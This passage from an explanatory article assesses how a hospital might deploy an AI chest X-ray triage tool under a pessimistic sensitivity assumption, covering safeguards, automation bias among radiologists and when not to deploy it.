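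The second use is much safer than it first appears. If 100 X-rays are waiting, each takes two minutes to read, and the tool flags 12, an unflagged X-ray falls at most 12 places behind where it would be in order of arrival. A patient whose collapse the tool missed therefore waits at most 24 minutes longer than she would have without the tool. If the tool had flagged her image, she would on average have had her result almost an hour and a half sooner than without the tool, so most of the harm from a missed flag is the loss of that earlier result.

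This calculation holds only for a fixed set of images. During the day, new flagged X-rays keep arriving and can repeatedly push back the same unflagged one, so the hospital needs the maximum waiting time suggested earlier. It must also keep the same number of radiologists, because the calculation no longer applies if managers cut reading hours on the grounds that the tool finds the urgent X-rays.

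### Where the 60% comes from

The figure is close to the 61.0% that Nakamura and colleagues measured for a commercial product on patients lying down. Other tests suggest that it is low but plausible. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four products on 2,040 patients at Danish hospitals and found sensitivities for collapsed lung from 63% to 90%. For small collapses and small amounts of fluid around the lung, sensitivity was as low as 9%. In *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, Carey (2025) previewed a conference presentation on nine products run on the same 394 X-rays, with sensitivities from 54.3% to 92.5%.

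Sensitivity depends on a tool's settings as well as on which tool is used. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, one tool's sensitivity for collapsed lungs fell from 70% to 30% as the researchers raised the confidence score required to flag one. It fell in steps of exactly ten points, which suggests the study included only about ten collapsed lungs. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* reports 100% sensitivity in emergency patients, but only 0.38% of them had a collapsed lung. At that rate, 1,000 X-rays would contain about four, and finding four out of four is consistent with a true sensitivity of 51%.

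| Assumed sensitivity | Where a similar result occurred | Missed flags per week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Emergency patients in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* | 0 |
| 92% | The vendor's brochure | 1.6 |
| 76% | Munich inpatients at the vendor's threshold (Rudolph and colleagues) | 4.8 |
| 60% | Patients lying down in Tokyo (Nakamura and colleagues) | 8 |
| 54% | The weakest of nine products (Carey) | 9.2 |
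| 30% | The strictest setting in *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* | 14 |

A hospital should use the result whose test conditions are closest to those missing from the vendor's evidence. If the vendor has no data on patients lying down, 60% is a fair assumption, and 50% would be defensible because it is the lower bound of the Tokyo confidence interval. If the patients can stand and the vendor lacks data only on a new scanner model, 60% is probably too harsh.

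The choice of figure hardly matters for two of the three uses. Leaving X-rays unread fails at every value in the table except 100%. Reordering the morning queue passes at every value, and would pass even if the tool found nothing, because the 24-minute limit depends on the number of flags, not on whether they are right. The figure matters mainly for the third use, where the result depends on how radiologists treat an unmarked image.

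### Safeguards other than human review

The FDA ranks design changes first among manufacturers' safeguards, followed by protective measures such as automatic shutdowns and alarms, and then warnings and training. Although a hospital can't redesign the X-ray tool, it can decide what to connect to it.

A hospital can restrict the tool's data sources, which is the closest it can get to changing the design. An X-ray file normally names the scanner model, so the hospital can send the tool images from tested models only. If it blocks the fifth model, the tool's sensitivity on that model's images no longer matters. The display must then read "not analysed" for those patients, or a radiologist may take the absence of a mark to mean that the tool found nothing. An attacker on the network could also forge the model name. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML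 submissions*, the measures the FDA recommends for AI devices include authenticating data, verifying inputs and detecting anomalies. The hospital can ask the vendor which of these the product has.

Input quality checks reject images that the tool is likely to misread, and patient rotation is a good candidate for such a check. In Tokyo, the software found 7 of 15 collapses in rotated patients and 69 of 99 in the others. But 30 of its 38 misses were in patients who weren't rotated, so rejecting every rotated image would have raised the share of collapses found only from 67% to 70% among the remaining images. A rotation check is worth having if it is cheap, but it doesn't justify a more ambitious use of the tool.

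With abstention, the tool gives no answer when a case looks unfamiliar or doubtful, and a person takes over. The software in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* could label a finding doubtful. About 11% of the collapsed lungs it labeled doubtful were real, while only 0.38% of all patients had one, so it makes sense to have a doctor read such images early. But abstention only works if the tool can detect that a case is difficult. If a scanner's software smooths away the thin line at the lung's edge, the image looks like a healthy lung, and the tool may confidently clear it.

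Known test cases can reveal a changed tool within a day. Each morning, the hospital runs the same 20 stored X-rays through the tool and compares the scores with the previous day's. The same file should produce the same score, so any difference means somebody has changed the version or the settings. Most of the 20 should be borderline cases, because an obvious collapsed lung would still trigger an alert after a moderate shift in scores. This check can't detect a scanner upgrade, because stored files don't pass through the scanners. To detect upgrades, technicians can regularly X-ray a phantom (a plastic model of a chest) on each machine, alongside the monitoring of alert numbers described earlier.

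Lowering the alert threshold also reduces misses, but it increases false alerts. When Rudolph and colleagues lowered it for the Munich inpatients, sensitivity rose from 76% to 96%, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Specificity fell to 71%, which at the example hospital would mean about 280 false alerts a week instead of 98.

Finally, the hospital needs a fallback plan in case the tool stops working. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. If the X-ray tool only reorders the queue, staff can return to reading in order of arrival. If it has been clearing X-rays, the hospital has to read nearly 900 more images a week, which takes about 15 hours at a minute each, and the radiologists who used to read them may have left.

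### How far human review can be trusted

Radiologists, whom most hospitals would name as their main safeguard, are a weaker safeguard than they look because of automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine. For the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

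| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate what happens in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated and cautions against applying the numbers directly to practice. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the gap reflects both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice.

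Newer experiments mostly find smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong advice lowered X-ray reading accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse, which is a concern for a busy emergency department.

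The most reassuring result comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so pathologists followed it to the patient's detriment in about one in ten of the cases where it erred. A tool with 60% sensitivity would be wrong much more often, giving its readers many more errors to catch.

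For the X-ray tool, these rates can determine whether marking images helps at all. Suppose radiologists working alone find 17 of the 20 collapses each week, and confirm 95% of those the tool flags. At 92% sensitivity, they would find 17.5 among the flagged cases alone, so the tool helps even if they overlook every collapse it misses. At 60%, they would find 11.4 among the flagged cases and would need to find 70% of the other eight to match their unaided result. If automation bias made them miss one in ten of the unflagged collapses they would otherwise find, as in the pathology trial, they would still find more than 70%. If their detection rate fell by 37 percentage points, like the accuracy of the very experienced readers in the mammography study, they would find about 15 collapses a week in total, two fewer than without the tool. The real result is likely to be worse than these estimates,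 because the collapses a tool misses are often ones that people also find hard to detect.

Telling staff to be careful doesn't solve the problem. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Showing physicians the sources behind an answer can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians a dermatology assistant that cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 from right to wrong. When the assistant was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant,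 but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder, but a hospital shouldn't count citations as a safeguard until it has checked how often they mislead.

It is better for the radiologist to record a finding before seeing the tool's output. Nakamura and colleagues had six intensive care doctors read X-rays this way. The experts' sensitivity didn't change significantly, and their specificity rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. The extra step takes time, and it doesn't work if the tool also reorders the queue, because a radiologist who reaches the back knows that the tool raised no alert. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of the opposite failing, "algorithmic aversion", in which people reject the machine's information.

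### Objections to assuming the worst

The pessimistic figure is partly a guess, so a hospital that has assumed 60% should never quote it as the tool's sensitivity. The guess does little harm if the hospital tries several values and its decision stays the same, as it did for two of the three uses. If the decision changes, as it does for marking images, the hospital knows which number it needs to measure first.

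The harder objection is that restricting a tool can harm patients. In Tokyo, the three residents found 46.8% of collapses on their own and 57.3% with the software, so at 20 such collapses a week they would miss about two more without it. For large collapses, their sensitivity rose from 71.4% to 88.9%. A hospital that banned the tool for patients lying down because of the 61% figure would be taking it away from the doctors who benefited most. The gain in practice could be smaller, because the study covered one hospital and six readers, and the test included more collapsed lungs than doctors would normally see. Still, the hospital has to compare the tool's worst case with how doctors perform without it, not with perfect care, since even the experts found only 65.6% unaided. It can reasonably forbid using the tool to clear X-rays because of the 61% figure and still allow it for a second look.

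Assuming 60% sensitivity for every product, whatever the vendor shows, can also remove the vendor's reason to test. Hospitals can avoid this by telling vendors in advance how each piece of evidence would change the assumption. Suppose the vendor shows that its tool detects 92 of 100 confirmed collapses on the fifth scanner model. The hospital can then replace 60% with 85%, the lower end of the confidence interval. Radiologists would now need to find only 28% of the unflagged collapses for the tool to help, so the hospital could stop requiring them to record a finding first, which would save them time on every image. On security, the FDA similarly lets manufacturers justify assuming something milder than the worst case. It also advises them to pass a remaining risk to users only after assessing it and explaining it properly, and a vendor that provides no information about a scanner has done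 neither.

A hospital with limited staff should spend most of its effort on ordinary changes, because scanner upgrades and changes in patients happen all the time, while tampering with an X-ray requires an attacker with access and a motive. But tampering is a real threat. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 lists crafted inputs and poisoned training data among the threats to AI devices. Laboratory attacks have also fooled collapsed-lung detectors. Against an attacker, 60% isn't pessimistic, because the attacker can choose which patient the tool misses. As long as radiologists read every X-ray promptly, the hospital doesn't need a separate plan for such attacks, since hiding a collapsed lung from the tool would only briefly delay the diagnosis. Altering the image enough to fool the radiologist as well is a danger with or without AI.

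### When not to deploy

Sometimes the use a hospital wants does not pass. A small hospital without a radiologist at night might want the tool to decide which patients can go home, which amounts to leaving unflagged X-rays unread. The hospital should refuse that use, however short of staff it is. It could still have the doctor on duty read each image before consulting the tool, and have a radiologist read all the images in the morning.

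In other hospitals, the safe use isn't worth paying for, even though its worst case is harmless. If radiologists already read emergency X-rays within ten minutes, moving some to the front of the queue saves almost no time, while the tool raises about 110 alerts a week, 98 of them false.

The hospital should also decline if it can't keep the safeguards running, for instance because nobody has time to check the morning test cases or enforce the limit on waiting. It should decline, too, if a rival product comes with the missing evidence. The nine products that Carey describes differed by 38 percentage points in sensitivity on the same X-rays, so a hospital that buys an untested tool and adds precautions may be compensating for choosing the wrong product.
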